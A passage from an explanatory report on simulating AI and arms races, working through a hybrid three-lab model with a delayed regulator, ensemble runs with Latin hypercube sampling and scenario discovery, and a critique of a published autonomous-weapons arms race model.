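There appears to be no published hybrid model of the AI race, and no well-known one of an arms race. One reason may be that hybrid modellers mostly work on healthcare, supply chains and manufacturing, the main applications Brailsford and colleagues found in their review. Most of the models they reviewed also combined system dynamics with discrete-event simulation, which follows items through steps such as queues, rather than with agent-based models.

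The two hybrids above each contain something a race model needs. The project model shows how pressure affects the work inside an organisation, but it doesn't include a rival organisation. The diffusion model has many nations that influence each other, but none of them gains by being first, and a country loses nothing when its neighbour gets mobile phones. A hybrid model of the AI race would have to add these incentives, and nobody has yet shown that it would forecast better than a single-method model.

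### Common faults in the coupling

Joining two parts that work well separately can create new errors, such as counting the same reaction twice. In the example of Richardson's arms race that settled at 10 units on each side, each country reacted to the other's arms with a strength of 0.3. Suppose a modeller leaves this reaction in the stock-and-flow equations and also gives each country a decision rule to buy more arms when its rival does. If the rule is as strong as the reaction in the equations, the total reaction is 0.6, and the arsenals grow without limit. To avoid this, the modeller can list every causal link with the part that contains it and check that each link appears only once.

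Mismatched units are hard to notice. A rule such as "cut safety testing by 10% when behind" has no time unit. A lab that stays behind for a year keeps 90% of its testing if the model runs in yearly steps, but only 28% if it runs in monthly steps.

Another error of this kind is to use an amount as if it were a rate. This may have happened in the project model by Pessoa and colleagues. Its 15 tasks contain at most 228 units of work, but an appendix reports that the stock of work to do averaged 465 units in the parallel project, and the stock of work under client review averaged 811 in the sequential one. The agents' remaining effort, which is an amount, drives the weekly flows, so the model may be adding the same work again every week. Checking that the work in all the stocks adds up to the work in the project would have caught this.

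The coupling can also add unintended delays. If the labs respond to last quarter's stocks and the model updates those stocks from last quarter's orders, a change in one lab's behaviour takes half a year to reach its rivals. Delays can determine whether a race settles, so the modeller should measure this one by suddenly changing one lab's behaviour and counting the steps until the others respond.

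Finally, a flow that depends on only a few agents can be very noisy, because chance differences between them rarely cancel out. A stock smooths out some of this noise, but a threshold can turn it into a lasting change. For example, one month of unusually high orders might trigger an export ban that stays in force for the rest of the run. The noise may be realistic when there are only three labs, so the solution is to keep it and run the model many times.

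A single run of the project model could be misleading. Pessoa and colleagues report durations of 171, 208, 222 and 264 weeks in different places for the same five-person sequential project. If chance accounts for this 93-week range, it matters more than team size, because the slowest and fastest teams to finish the sequential project in their main comparison were 86 weeks apart.

### Whether a hybrid is necessary

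A sceptic could say that modellers can avoid the difficulty of coupling two models by building only one. A system dynamics modeller can give each lab its own stocks, or an agent-based modeller can add a shared variable for the chip supply.

Swinerd describes several models that put agents inside a system dynamics program. In one, Sterman simulated the rise and fall of scientific theories. Each theory has its own stocks, including scientists' confidence in it, and new theories appear at random, at a rate that depends on the state of the dominant theory. Akkermans modeled a supply network of competing companies in the same way and found the approach "feasible, and even advantageous". Swinerd doubts that such models count as hybrids, because they use only one method.

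A small race can probably be modelled with system dynamics alone, since three labs with four stocks each need only twelve equations. Separate agents become more convenient when labs can merge, new labs can enter, or each lab remembers what its rivals did and chooses among several actions. An agent-based model with shared variables can handle all of this. But if those variables accumulate and feed back on each other, the model contains a small system dynamics model, even if its builder doesn't call it one, and needs the same checks on units and time steps.

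A stronger reason to keep the two parts distinct is that people may already trust one of them. Nguyen and colleagues used a standard epidemic model inside each care home partly because the government modellers they worked with knew and accepted it. They could also test that part separately, by comparing it with an agent-based version and with a version without randomness. A race model could similarly use an established forecast of chip production or electricity supply as one part. However, hybrids take longer to build and require skill in both methods, and the software can be expensive.

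Eldabi and colleagues suggest first asking whether one method would be enough for the whole problem. A modeller who has already built a hybrid can answer this by ablation, removing one part to see whether a result depends on it. The modeller replaces the labs with one average lab and runs the model again, then restores the labs and runs it with the stocks held constant. If the result still appears after either change, the part removed in that run isn't needed to produce it.

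The project model might not pass. Pessoa and colleagues summarise its coupling as

$$X_{t+1} = U\big(X_t,\, V(X_t)\big),$$

where $X_t$ is the state of all the agents, $V$ adds up their remaining work, and $U$ is the rule that updates them. No stock appears in this equation. The model could calculate schedule pressure directly from the tasks, so the team might behave in exactly the same way without the stock-and-flow part.

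## A small hybrid model worked through with numbers

This hybrid model is small enough to work out with a calculator. It has three labs as agents, one shared stock and, later, a regulator. All the numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic short and make the effects easy to see.

### Three labs and one stock

Labs A, B and C start with capabilities of 10, 8 and 6. The stock is safety knowledge, which all three labs add to. It starts at 24, the same as the labs' total capability.

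At the start of each year, every lab compares itself with the leader. A lab with at least 75% of the leader's capability chooses a safety share of 0.3, and a lab further behind chooses 0.1. The rest of its effort goes into speed. If $C_i$ is lab $i$'s capability, $s_i$ its safety share and $K$ the stock of safety knowledge, then

$$C_i(t+1) = C_i(t)\,\big[1 + 0.5\,(1 - s_i)\big], \qquad K(t+1) = K(t) + \sum_i s_i\, C_i(t).$$

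A lab with a share of 0.3 therefore grows by 35% a year, and a lab with a share of 0.1 grows by 45%. The second equation assumes that more capable labs do more useful safety research. The *gap* is total capability minus safety knowledge, and a larger gap means more danger.

Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment found weak evidence that falling behind encourages Unsafe play, which gives the labs' rule some support. However, the opponent's last move mattered more, and the rule ignores it. Theory gives another reason for a lagging firm to hurry. Under the "pacing" strategy in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the firm that is behind always races until it catches up, because slowing down would give the leader less reason to wait for it.

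The shares themselves have less support. *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates real shares by having a language model classify the titles of labs' publications. This measures what labs publish, which may differ a lot from how they divide their staff and chips.

In the first year, A and B choose 0.3. C has only 60% of A's capability, so it chooses 0.1. The stock gains 3 units from A, 2.4 from B and 0.6 from C, which brings it to 30. Total capability rises to 33, so the gap is 3. The table continues the calculation, using unrounded values for the gap.

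| Year | A | B | C | C as a share of A | Total capability | Safety knowledge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 60% | 24.0 | 24.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 13.5 | 10.8 | 8.7 | 64% | 33.0 | 30.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 18.2 | 14.6 | 12.6 | 69% | 45.4 | 38.2 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 24.6 | 19.7 | 18.3 | 74% | 62.6 | 49.3 | 13.3 |
| 4 | 33.2 | 26.6 | 26.5 | 80% | 86.3 | 64.4 | 21.9 |

Lab C just misses the 75% mark in year 3 and passes it in year 4, when it goes back to a share of 0.3.

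Subtracting the second equation from the sum of the first over all the labs gives the yearly change in the gap:

$$G(t+1) - G(t) = \sum_i C_i(t)\,\big(0.5 - 1.5\,s_i\big).$$

At a share of 0.3, each unit of capability adds 0.05 to the gap every year. At 0.1 it adds 0.35, seven times as much. Lab C starts with a quarter of the total capability but accounts for 2.1 of the gap's first-year increase of 3. The gap stops growing only if the labs' average share, weighted by capability, reaches one third. Because 0.3 is below that threshold, the race in this model gets slowly more dangerous even if no lab falls behind.

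### The same race with the labs averaged

If three average labs, each with a capability of 8, replace the original three, no lab is behind, so all of them choose 0.3 every year. After four years, total capability is 79.7 and safety knowledge is 71.8. The gap is about 8.0, little more than a third of what it was before.

The whole difference of 14.0 comes from lab C's four years of reduced safety. C ends with a capability of 26.5 instead of 19.9, which adds 6.6 to the gap, and contributes only 4.56 units of safety knowledge instead of 11.94, which adds the other 7.4. The labs' unequal starting positions make no difference by themselves. If A, B and C started at 10, 8 and 6 and all kept their shares at 0.3, the total and the stock would be exactly the same as in the averaged version.

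Nothing in the averaged version shows that anything is missing. Its labs follow the same rule as before, but the part of the rule about falling behind never applies.

Removing the labs' differences therefore changes the result, so the agent-based part is necessary. The stock is easier to do without, because the labs would behave the same way if it didn't exist. So far it only records their results, and information passes from the labs to the stock but not back.

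### A regulator that arrives late

Suppose a regulator supplies the missing feedback by requiring every lab to have a safety share of at least 0.3 once the gap passes 5. The stock now affects the labs that fill it, so the coupling is integrated. The gap passes 5 in year 2, when it reaches 7.3. The requirement first applies to the shares that labs choose in year 3 if the delay is one year, or in year 4 if it is two.

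| Year | No regulator | Averaged labs | One-year delay | Two-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 7.3 | 2.8 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 13.3 | 5.0 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| 4 | 21.9 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 21.9 |

With the one-year delay, the rule forces lab C to raise its share in year 3. Each unit of C's capability then adds 0.05 to the gap instead of 0.35. C has 18.3 units, so the final gap is 5.5 smaller, at about 16.4. A regulator that acted immediately, in year 2, would have reduced the gap to 12.6.

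With the two-year delay, the rule changes nothing, because lab C has caught up and restored its safety share on its own by year 4. From then on, all three labs grow at the same rate and none falls behind again. Every lab complies, so a regulator who judged the rule by compliance would call it a success. But the gap keeps growing, to about 26.2 in year 5, because a share of 0.3 is below the one third needed to hold the gap steady.

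The two-year case is the most interesting result because the danger comes from a burst of carelessness that ends before the rule takes effect. This pattern may not hold with different numbers.

Several proposals resemble the regulator's rule. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, suggests setting thresholds in advance for risky kinds of automated AI research. A company that exceeded one would have an incentive to move resources into safety or wider use of existing AI. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a minimum share of computing capacity for safety, starting at around 5% and rising to perhaps 25%. The government would adjust the minimum as it measured how capable the models were becoming.

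A real regulator would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, since much of the work is both. AI Futures Project would therefore require labs to publish the code and results of their safety work, with limited exceptions. A lab that used its safety capacity to improve its models would then do all the work itself but share the benefit with its competitors.

Some safety work would also advance capabilities. In estimating the effect of a 25% minimum, AI Futures Project assumes that the safety work advances capabilities as much as an extra 5% of computing capacity would, which is a fifth of the safety effort. If the same fraction applied in the three-lab model, the share needed to hold the gap steady would rise from 33% to 36%.

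There are also reasons to expect a delay. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* considers two labs that each have private evidence about danger. A lab that shares its evidence may seem to be exaggerating to slow its rival, so even a convincing warning can fail to produce joint action. AI Futures Project recommends piloting safety minimums of 5–20% now, partly to work out the details before they are urgent. In the three-lab model, preparation that shortened the delay from two years to one would reduce the gap by 5.5 units.

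The model probably overestimates the rule's effect once it arrives. Its labs divide their effort between safety and speed, so more safety always means less speed. Real labs also use their chips to serve customers, and they could take the extra safety capacity from there. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, raising every lab's safety share from 5% to 25% leads the labs to increase capability research from 50% of their capacity to 75%, which leaves nothing for customers. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%, but it would fall to 4.1% if a common rule also set the labs' research share.

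The labs in that model earn nothing from serving customers, so the model overstates how readily real labs would give that up. But AI Futures Project takes the loophole seriously enough to pair its safety minimum with a second minimum, which would have labs use about 70% of their capacity to serve customers. With 25% for safety, only 5% would remain for capability research.

A safety requirement could backfire. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that develops a general-purpose AI and another that adapts it for a specialised use. A weak safety threshold that applies only to the second company can make the final product less safe than no regulation. The three-lab model can't produce this result because its labs don't change their plans in anticipation of what the regulator or another company will do.

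### The trouble with the scale

The labs' rule uses a threshold of "75% of the leader's capability", which requires a scale with a true zero. Twenty degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as ten, because zero Celsius is only the freezing point of water. The Effective Altruism Forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that measures of AI capability also lack a true zero and, worse, that a one-point step may not mean the same improvement everywhere on the scale.

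The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability index, scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5, released more than a year later, scores 150. Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore has 87% of GPT-5's score, so a lab with nothing better would be above the 75% mark and not count as lagging. If Epoch had subtracted 100 from every score, the differences between models would be the same, but the figure would be 60% and the lab would count as lagging. Epoch warns that the absolute values are meaningless and that only comparisons between models are useful. Epoch still holds that, in theory, ten points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. But according to the forum post, this follows from the curve that Epoch assumes between capability and test scores, and other curves can fit the data just as well.

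A modeller can avoid this part of the problem by measuring the lag in time. A lab growing by 35% a year takes about eleven and a half months to go from 75% of a given level to 100%, so the modeller could have a lab cut its safety share when it is more than about a year behind. People can estimate such a lag, though only roughly. AI Futures Project, for example, puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months.

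The gap is harder to fix, because it subtracts safety knowledge from capability as if the two had the same units. Nobody knows how much safety research it takes to offset a given increase in capability. If each year's research added 1.5 times as much to the stock of safety knowledge, with everything else unchanged, the gap would end at 1.7 instead of 21.9. It would never pass 5, so the regulator would never act. The starting value of 24 is just as arbitrary, chosen only to make the gap start at zero.

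The result also depends on the order of the arithmetic. If the model calculated each year's safety research from the labs' capability at the end of the year instead of the beginning, the final gap would be 7.3. Neither version is more correct, and yearly steps are too coarse for a race this fast. So readers can't use the example to determine how dangerous a race is, in which year it becomes dangerous, or how long a regulator can safely delay.

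The model can still support a comparison that doesn't depend on the units. When lab C cuts its safety share, total capability rises and safety knowledge falls, so the gap is larger than in the averaged version whatever positive value each unit of research has. The date when lab C catches up doesn't depend on the safety scale either, but the date when the regulator notices a problem does.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also subtracts a safety level from capability, but it can leave the scale abstract because it proves which kinds of equilibrium exist on either side of certain cutoffs. It counts only the leader's capability. Under that rule, C's extra capability would do no harm in the three-lab model because C never takes the lead. Only the lost safety knowledge would matter.

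Converting the gap into a probability requires another invented number. If each unit of gap at the start of a year added 1 percentage point to the yearly rate of disaster, the chance of a disaster within four years would be 21% with the three different labs and 9% with the average ones. These percentages depend on the same arbitrary scale as the gap, even though they look more meaningful.

A better solution is to define safety knowledge by its effect on the risk. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a stock $S$ of safety knowledge multiplies the rate of catastrophe by $e^{-S}$. A year of research at the normal safety share adds about 1.03 units, which cuts the rate at every later level of capability to 36% of what it would have been. Li Gan fitted this number to somebody else's rough judgement about the effect of regulation, so it isn't a measurement either. But a safety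 researcher could dispute the size of this effect, which isn't possible with a gap of 21.9.

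## Running thousands of simulated futures and grouping them

The three-lab model ended with a gap of 21.9, but the gap would have been 1.7 if safety research had been one and a half times as productive. Nobody knows how productive safety research is, so neither number is a forecast. A single run shows only what follows from one set of guesses, so a modeller can learn more from an *ensemble*, a large set of runs with different parameters, rules or random draws.

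*Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026) traces this approach to Bankes, who distinguished consolidative from exploratory modelling. Consolidative modelling combines established knowledge into a single model that can credibly stand in for the real system. In exploratory modelling, researchers assume that many models are plausible and run them to see how the conclusions differ. Exploratory modelling suits technology races because even the value of being first is unknown.

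### Choosing the settings

The modeller first chooses a lowest and a highest plausible value for every uncertain parameter. Trying every combination soon becomes impossible, since ten parameters with five values each would take almost ten million runs. Drawing values at random needs fewer runs, but can by chance leave part of a range almost unsampled.

*Latin hypercube sampling* avoids such gaps. For 5,000 runs, it divides each parameter's range into 5,000 equal slices and draws one value from each slice. It then shuffles each parameter's values separately and combines them into 5,000 settings. Here is a sample of four runs for the three-lab model, with a regulator's delay of 0 to 4 years and a productivity of safety research between 0.5 and 1.5:

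| Run | Regulator's delay (years) | Productivity of safety research |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.43 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 0.88 |

The sample includes each quarter of both ranges exactly once, but only four of the sixteen possible combinations of quarters. If the danger comes from an unusual combination, such as a long delay with very unproductive research, the modeller needs many more runs to find it.

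In a hybrid model, the labs' decision rule can also vary between runs. For example, they could calculate their payoffs in a third of the runs, imitate each other in another third, and follow a rule fitted to human players in the rest.

If the model includes chance, the modeller also has to run each setting several times with new random draws. Suppose one setting leads to a race in all 20 runs and another in 6 of 20. Chance hardly affects whether a race occurs at the first setting but matters a lot at the second, and a single run of each would not show this difference.

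Running 5,000 settings 20 times each, with three labs that each decide once a quarter for ten years, requires 12 million decisions. Computing them with a formula is easy, but generating them with a language model is slow and expensive.

### Grouping trajectories by shape

The modeller must then decide what to record from each run. Many studies record a single number, such as a variable's final value. Steinmann, Auping and Kwakkel (2020), in *Behavior-based scenario discovery using time series clustering*, warn that this can hide changes over time that matter for a decision. In the three-lab model, lab C returns to a safety share of 0.3 by year 4. A modeller who recorded only the final safety shares would see three equally careful labs and miss the four years in which C cut back.

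The alternative is to group whole trajectories by their shape. Steinmann, van der Zwet and Keijser (2024), in *Simulation-based generation and analysis of multidimensional future scenarios with time series clustering*, did this with a system dynamics model of a fictional protest movement. They ran the model 1,000 times, without repeating any run because it has no randomness, and recorded how many protests and experienced protesters there were over time.

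They sorted the runs with *k-means clustering*. This method starts with a chosen number of typical curves and assigns each run to the curve it most resembles. It then recalculates each typical curve from the runs assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

They measured resemblance with *dynamic time warping*, which stretches or squeezes parts of a curve in time to match it to another. Two runs with the same wave of protests at slightly different times can therefore end up in the same group. In a race model, this would help find runs in which testing collapses after a rival's release, whenever the release happens. It would be a poor way to check whether testing collapses before a regulator can act, because that depends on the dates.

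The study sorts its simulated runs into five groups. In one, "Waves", protests surge, almost die out and then return. In another, "Hidden threat", protests are few, but a hard core of experienced protesters remains. Steinmann and colleagues settled on five partly by trying out the later steps of the analysis. They also cite advice to use four to six scenarios, since people tend to read three as low, medium and high. Another analyst could have sorted the same runs into four groups or six, so the number of groups isn't a finding about protests.

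### Finding the conditions behind a group

*Scenario discovery* is a search through an ensemble for the conditions that lead to a chosen kind of outcome. The result is usually a set of parameter ranges, such as "both states react within a year and the weaker one starts with a small army".

Two numbers describe how good a region is. Suppose 2,000 of 5,000 runs are races, and a region contains 1,000 runs, of which 800 are races. *Coverage* is the share of all the races that the region contains, and *density* is the share of the region's runs that are races:

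$$\text{coverage} = \frac{800}{2{,}000} = 40\%, \qquad \text{density} = \frac{800}{1{,}000} = 80\%.$$

The density is twice the share of races in the whole ensemble, which is 40%, so the conditions help predict races. But the other 1,200 races happen outside the region, perhaps for a different reason.

*Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) points out that raising density usually lowers coverage, and vice versa. A smaller region with 400 runs and 380 races would have a density of 95% but a coverage of 19%. A larger one with 2,500 runs and 1,500 races would have a density of 60% and a coverage of 75%. Someone looking for a reliable warning sign might prefer the smaller region, while a regulator who wants to prevent most races might prefer the larger one.

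The usual search method is the *Patient Rule Induction Method*, or PRIM. Arzamasov and Böhm (2019), in *Scenario Discovery via Rule Extraction*, describe its main stage, which works like this:

1. Start with a box that contains all the runs.
2. Try cutting a small share of the runs, such as 5%, from the top or bottom of each parameter's range.
3. Keep the cut that leaves the highest density.
4. Repeat until few runs are left, then let a person choose from the resulting series of boxes.

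A box that contains only runs of interest can still be of little use. EMA Workbench's tutorial *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python* has an example with 882 runs, of which 89 are of interest. The first box has a density of 100%, but it holds only 45 of those 89 runs and restricts six parameters. Few people could keep six conditions in mind at once, let alone explain why they matter.

PRIM is also unreliable in small ensembles. With 5,000 runs, a first slice of 5% contains 250 runs. If 40% of all runs are races, the share of races in that slice has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. With 200 runs, the slice contains only ten, and the standard error rises to 15 points. PRIM then often makes the wrong cut, and Arzamasov and Böhm found that the resulting boxes are largely random.

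Their remedy is to train a statistical model on the runs, use it to predict the outcomes of many more settings, and apply PRIM to the predictions. In their tests, this cut the number of runs needed by 75% on average. That reduction could make it more affordable to use language models as players, although the predictions may miss a rare outcome that appears in very few of the original runs.

The protest study shows how much the quality of the regions can vary:

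| Group | Share of all runs | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waves | 31% | 67% | 82% |
| Hidden threat | 8% | 61% | 76% |
| Intensity | 7% | 51% | 27% |
| Indifference | 18% | 30% | 81% |
| Flickering | 35% | 56% | 81% |

The region for "Hidden threat" is the most informative, because that group makes up 76% of the runs inside it, compared with 8% of all runs. The "Intensity" group's share is almost four times as high inside its region as among all runs, but nearly three quarters of the runs there still belong to other groups.

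Steinmann and colleagues checked the regions by drawing new settings from each one and rerunning the model. They judged by eye that the new trajectories resembled the old ones in all five groups. Even "Intensity" passed, which suggests the test was lenient. Counting how many new runs fell into the right group would have been stricter.

### Two states racing in autonomous weapons

*Understanding Arms Races for Autonomous Military Capabilities* (Wilmes and van Waas, 2024) applies these methods to an arms race. In its system dynamics model, two fictional states, a leading nation A and a rising nation B, build drones and other weapons that can operate with little human control. The model extends Jay Forrester's 1984 version of Richardson's equations. The paper builds on *Modelling a Race for Autonomy* (Wilmes, 2023), a more detailed master's thesis at the Dutch research organisation TNO.

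Each nation has the same three sets of stocks and flows:

- *Planning* tracks the nation's economy and its budget for autonomous systems, which competes with spending on personnel and other weapons.
- *Build-up* has one stock of systems under development and another of systems in service. A nation estimates its rival's systems and orders enough to keep a desired margin of superiority.
- *Technology* tracks how sophisticated and how autonomous the systems are. If the rival's systems get better, the desired margin rises.

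Nation A starts with the larger economy, more autonomous systems and better technology, while Nation B's economy generally grows faster. Nothing the nations do changes the pace of economic growth or AI progress. The model leaves out war, diplomacy, trade and allies.

Wilmes and van Waas ran the model 5,000 times with Latin hypercube sampling. Each run covers 30 years. They count a run as an arms race if either nation's defence spending rises by more than 50% within five years. In Wilmes's thesis, defence spending is a share of GDP, so a budget that only keeps pace with economic growth doesn't count. A rise from 1% of GDP to 1.6% counts, as does a rise to 50%.

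About 40% of the runs are races. In 79% of these, both nations' spending rises past the threshold. In 9% only A's does, and in 13% only B's. The winner is the nation with the higher total after 30 years when its number of systems is multiplied by their average effectiveness.

Wilmes and van Waas tested two kinds of policy. The first is an agreed cap on autonomy, under which a system can carry out its own suggestions only after a human approves them. In the second, A hinders B by restricting B's funding once B has as many systems as A, and B's access to chips, sensors and skilled staff once B's systems are as good as A's. They also tested the reverse, with B hindering A. The last column below follows from the other three.

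| Policy | Runs with a race | A wins if there is a race | A wins if there is none | A wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 26% | 50% | 40% |
| Cap on autonomy | 29% | 12% | 49% | 38% |
| A hinders B | 10% | 87% | 85% | 85% |
| Each hinders the other | 0% | – | 97% | 97% |

The cap hardly changes A's overall share of wins, even though A wins only 12% of the remaining races, instead of 26%. The cap also prevents some races that B would have won, which the share of wins within races doesn't show.

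The 29% figure appears to be an average of three versions of the cap. In Wilmes's table, races occur in 24% of runs if the cap applies from the start, 30% if it begins after 15 years, and 32% if it begins once a nation has exceeded the permitted level. In this model, an early agreement prevents about twice as many races as a late one.

Hindering the rival works so well partly because of how the study defines a race. A nation that can't get funding can't raise its spending by 50%. Restricting only B's funding reduces races to 14% of runs, whereas restricting only its technology leaves them at 35%. When both nations hinder each other, races disappear, which Wilmes says is to be expected. In the model, these measures also cost nothing and never fail. The paper's real-world examples include trade embargoes, disinformation and the assassination of scientists, any of which could make a conflict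 worse.

The definition can also count runs that are hardly races. When A restricts the autonomy of B's systems, B needs more people to operate them. B's spending jumps in about 7% of the runs, which Wilmes attributes to the cost of training these recruits. Only 10% of runs count as races under this policy, so many of those races may reflect little more than training costs.

In races without any policy, B wins about three times out of four. Wilmes and van Waas attribute this mainly to A's stricter ethical standards, which they represent by giving A more operators per system. They suggest that A might reconsider those standards. But the ranges they chose give A a large handicap. A needs between 0.5 and 10 operators per system and B between 0.01 and 2, and A's personnel are also more expensive. On average, the operators of one system cost A about 14 times as much as they cost B. The model shows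 the effect of this handicap, but a government can't use it to learn whether human control is really so expensive.

Races are most common when both nations react quickly, B starts with a weak military, and B overestimates A's autonomous systems. Wilmes found these conditions with PRIM, but they cover only about a quarter of the races, so he also compared each parameter's average value in runs with and without a race. This suggests that B's AI tends to advance faster in runs with a race, but comparing one parameter at a time can miss conditions that matter only in combination.

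Clustering didn't separate the races much either. When Wilmes sorted them into three groups by the shape of A's spending, 93% fell into one group, in which spending mostly rises and then levels off.

### Two claims that don't match the numbers

Wilmes and van Waas write in their abstract that "most simulation runs lead to arms races", except when A keeps a strong economy and B can't develop high-tech systems. Yet 60% of all runs have no race. The claim could still be true of just the runs outside the exception, but the results section doesn't count those separately. Someone who read only the abstract would probably conclude that races are the normal outcome.

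The other claim is that the cap on autonomy may be counterproductive because nations that can't compete on quality have to compete on numbers, which "exacerbates arms races". But the cap reduces arms races from 40% of runs to 29%.

Both could be true if the cap prevents some races and makes the remaining ones larger. To test this, the modeller would need to compare how many weapons the nations build, or how much they spend, in races with and without the cap. The published tables show only how often races happen and who wins them. The argument about quantity is plausible, but the reported results don't support a general claim that the cap makes matters worse.

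Comparing the same settings with and without the cap would also help, because a fall of 11 percentage points could mean that the cap prevents races in 11% of runs and causes none, or that it prevents them in 20% and causes them in 9%. The cap would be safe in every future the model can produce in the first case, but in the second its effect would depend heavily on which of those futures resembles ours.

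### Why shares of runs are not probabilities

Reading the 40% as the chance of an arms race assumes that every value in a range is equally likely and that every parameter is independent of the others. The modeller has usually not shown that either is true. Wilmes warns that sampling evenly can't distinguish probable worlds from improbable ones, and Steinmann and colleagues give the same warning about the sizes of their protest groups.

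In about two thirds of the simulated races, at least one nation spends more than 46% of its GDP on defence, which is hard to believe. Wilmes keeps these runs because the purpose is to find the conditions for a race, not to predict its cost. That is reasonable, but excluding them would cut the share of runs that produce a race from 40% to less than 20%. In a separate test with extreme parameter values, the share rose to 75%.

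Even with the same ranges, the share of runs that produce races can depend on how the modeller expresses a parameter. The nations in the model take between 0.7 and 2 years to change their desired margin of superiority. Each nation reacts within a year in 23% of runs if every reaction time in this range is equally likely, but in 46% if every reaction speed (one divided by the time) is equally likely. Fast reactions make races more common, so this choice would change the share, and nothing in the model favours either option.

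In the three-lab model without a regulator, the final gap is about $62.3 - 40.4q$, where $q$ is the productivity of safety research and was 1 in the original example. The gap therefore ends above 20 whenever $q$ is below about 1.05. This threshold does not depend on the range from which the modeller samples $q$, but the share of runs below it does. If the modeller samples $q$ evenly from 0.5 to 1.5, the gap ends above 20 in 55% of runs. With a range of 1 to 2, it does so in 5%.

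For this reason, the conditions that scenario discovery finds are usually more useful than the shares, though they still depend partly on the parameter ranges. With many parameters, PRIM chooses its cuts by density, which is a share of runs, so changing the range of one parameter can move the boundaries of the others.

### The case for exploratory modelling in AI governance

A government might have reason to pay for an ensemble even if it can't give probabilities. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that the usual approach of predicting first and then acting fails in two ways when uncertainty is deep. People may never agree on the prediction and so never act, or they may trust it too much and have no plan if it turns out wrong.

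Mengesha recommends *robust decision making*, which means testing each strategy in hundreds of plausible futures and looking for strategies that work acceptably in most of them. One common measure is *regret*, the difference between a strategy's result in a given future and the best result any available strategy could have achieved in that future.

Suppose a government can prepare now for a pause in AI development or wait. The numbers below are invented costs:

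| | Slow progress | Fast progress |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare now | 3 | 3 |
| Wait | 0 | 10 |

Preparing has a regret of 3 if progress is slow, and waiting has a regret of 7 if progress is fast. A government that wants to minimize its largest regret will prepare, without having to agree on the probability of fast progress. If it minimized expected cost instead, it would have to estimate that probability, and experts dispute such estimates. It would then prepare only if its estimate was above 30%.

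The next step is to search for the futures in which the chosen strategy fails. Wilmes did this for the strategy with the fewest races, which was to hinder the rival. The remaining races tended to occur when A reacted quickly and B needed few people to run its systems. A planner can then look for another policy that works under those conditions, such as getting a third party to calm the two nations.

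Mengesha proposes a *Scenario Response Registry*, where AI labs, cloud providers and government agencies would file plans in advance for responding to specified scenarios. A public authority would then look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Scenario discovery could supply scenarios for the registry, because the regions it finds are defined by conditions that people can monitor.

*From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) calls simulation one of the most underused tools in AI governance. It recommends testing regulations in agent-based and system dynamics models before adopting them, to find unintended consequences and see how people adapt. Such a test could find, for example, that a regulator arrives just after the problem has passed, as happens in the three-lab model. Sytsma's 4,000 runs of a race for economic dominance explore an AI race on a larger scale, though they use only system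 dynamics.

The strongest objection is that someone still has to choose the ranges, and that choice can decide the result. In the example above, a government that thought fast progress implausible could leave it out of the table, and waiting would then be best. Adding a future in which preparation backfires, with a cost of 12 for preparing and 0 for waiting, would also give waiting the smaller maximum regret. The dispute about how likely a future is has become a dispute about whether to include it, which a critic could reasonably call the same disagreement in a less visible form.

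Exploratory modelling still depends on judgement, as the objection says, but people can often agree that a future is possible when they can't agree whether its chance is 5% or 40%. A critic can also easily challenge a published range by widening it and running the model again. The modeller should do this first and report which conclusions change when each important range is widened or narrowed.

But wider ranges won't reveal a missing loop or a badly chosen decision rule, because every run shares the same structure. The autonomous weapons model has no setting that lets the two nations negotiate in response to a build-up, so 50,000 runs would be no more informative about negotiation than 5,000. The modeller has to build versions with different structures and include them in the ensemble.

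Modellers can also be tempted to call a number uncertain instead of looking it up, and Wilmes admits that the method carries this risk. For example, armies know fairly well how many people they need to operate the drones they already have. A range of 0.5 to 10 may be that wide more because the modeller had limited time to search than because the information was unavailable.

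## Deciding whether a simulated pattern is a new kind of risk

A search through an ensemble produces groups of runs that look alike, but runs can look alike for different reasons, so a striking group is not enough to establish a new risk. Safety testing might collapse in one run because the labs react to each other, and in another because investors leave and every lab cuts its budget. A *risk category* is a class of harms that share a causal mechanism, so these two runs belong in different categories even if their curves are identical, and they would need different remedies.

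There seems to be no standard procedure for getting from a group of runs to a category. A modeller could use these six steps:

1. Describe the path from the starting conditions to the harm.
2. Trace the feedback loop that produces the pattern.
3. Remove that loop. If the pattern remains, something else causes it.
4. Vary the agents' decision rules. If the pattern appears under only one rule, it may be an artefact.
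5. Compare the mechanism with published lists of risks.
6. Name a sign that people could observe in the world if the mechanism were real.

One pattern to test from the three-lab model is late regulation. With a two-year delay, the regulator's minimum safety share takes effect only after lab C has caught up and restored its own safety share.

### The path and the loop

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes a risk as a path from a hazard through an event to a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is an AI model with dangerous capabilities, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death.

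The late-regulation pattern has a hazard, because capability grows faster than safety knowledge. But the three-lab model contains no accidents, so the pattern has no event or consequence. To complete the path from hazard to consequence, the modeller would have to add an accident, such as the later failure of a flawed system that lab C releases in year 3.

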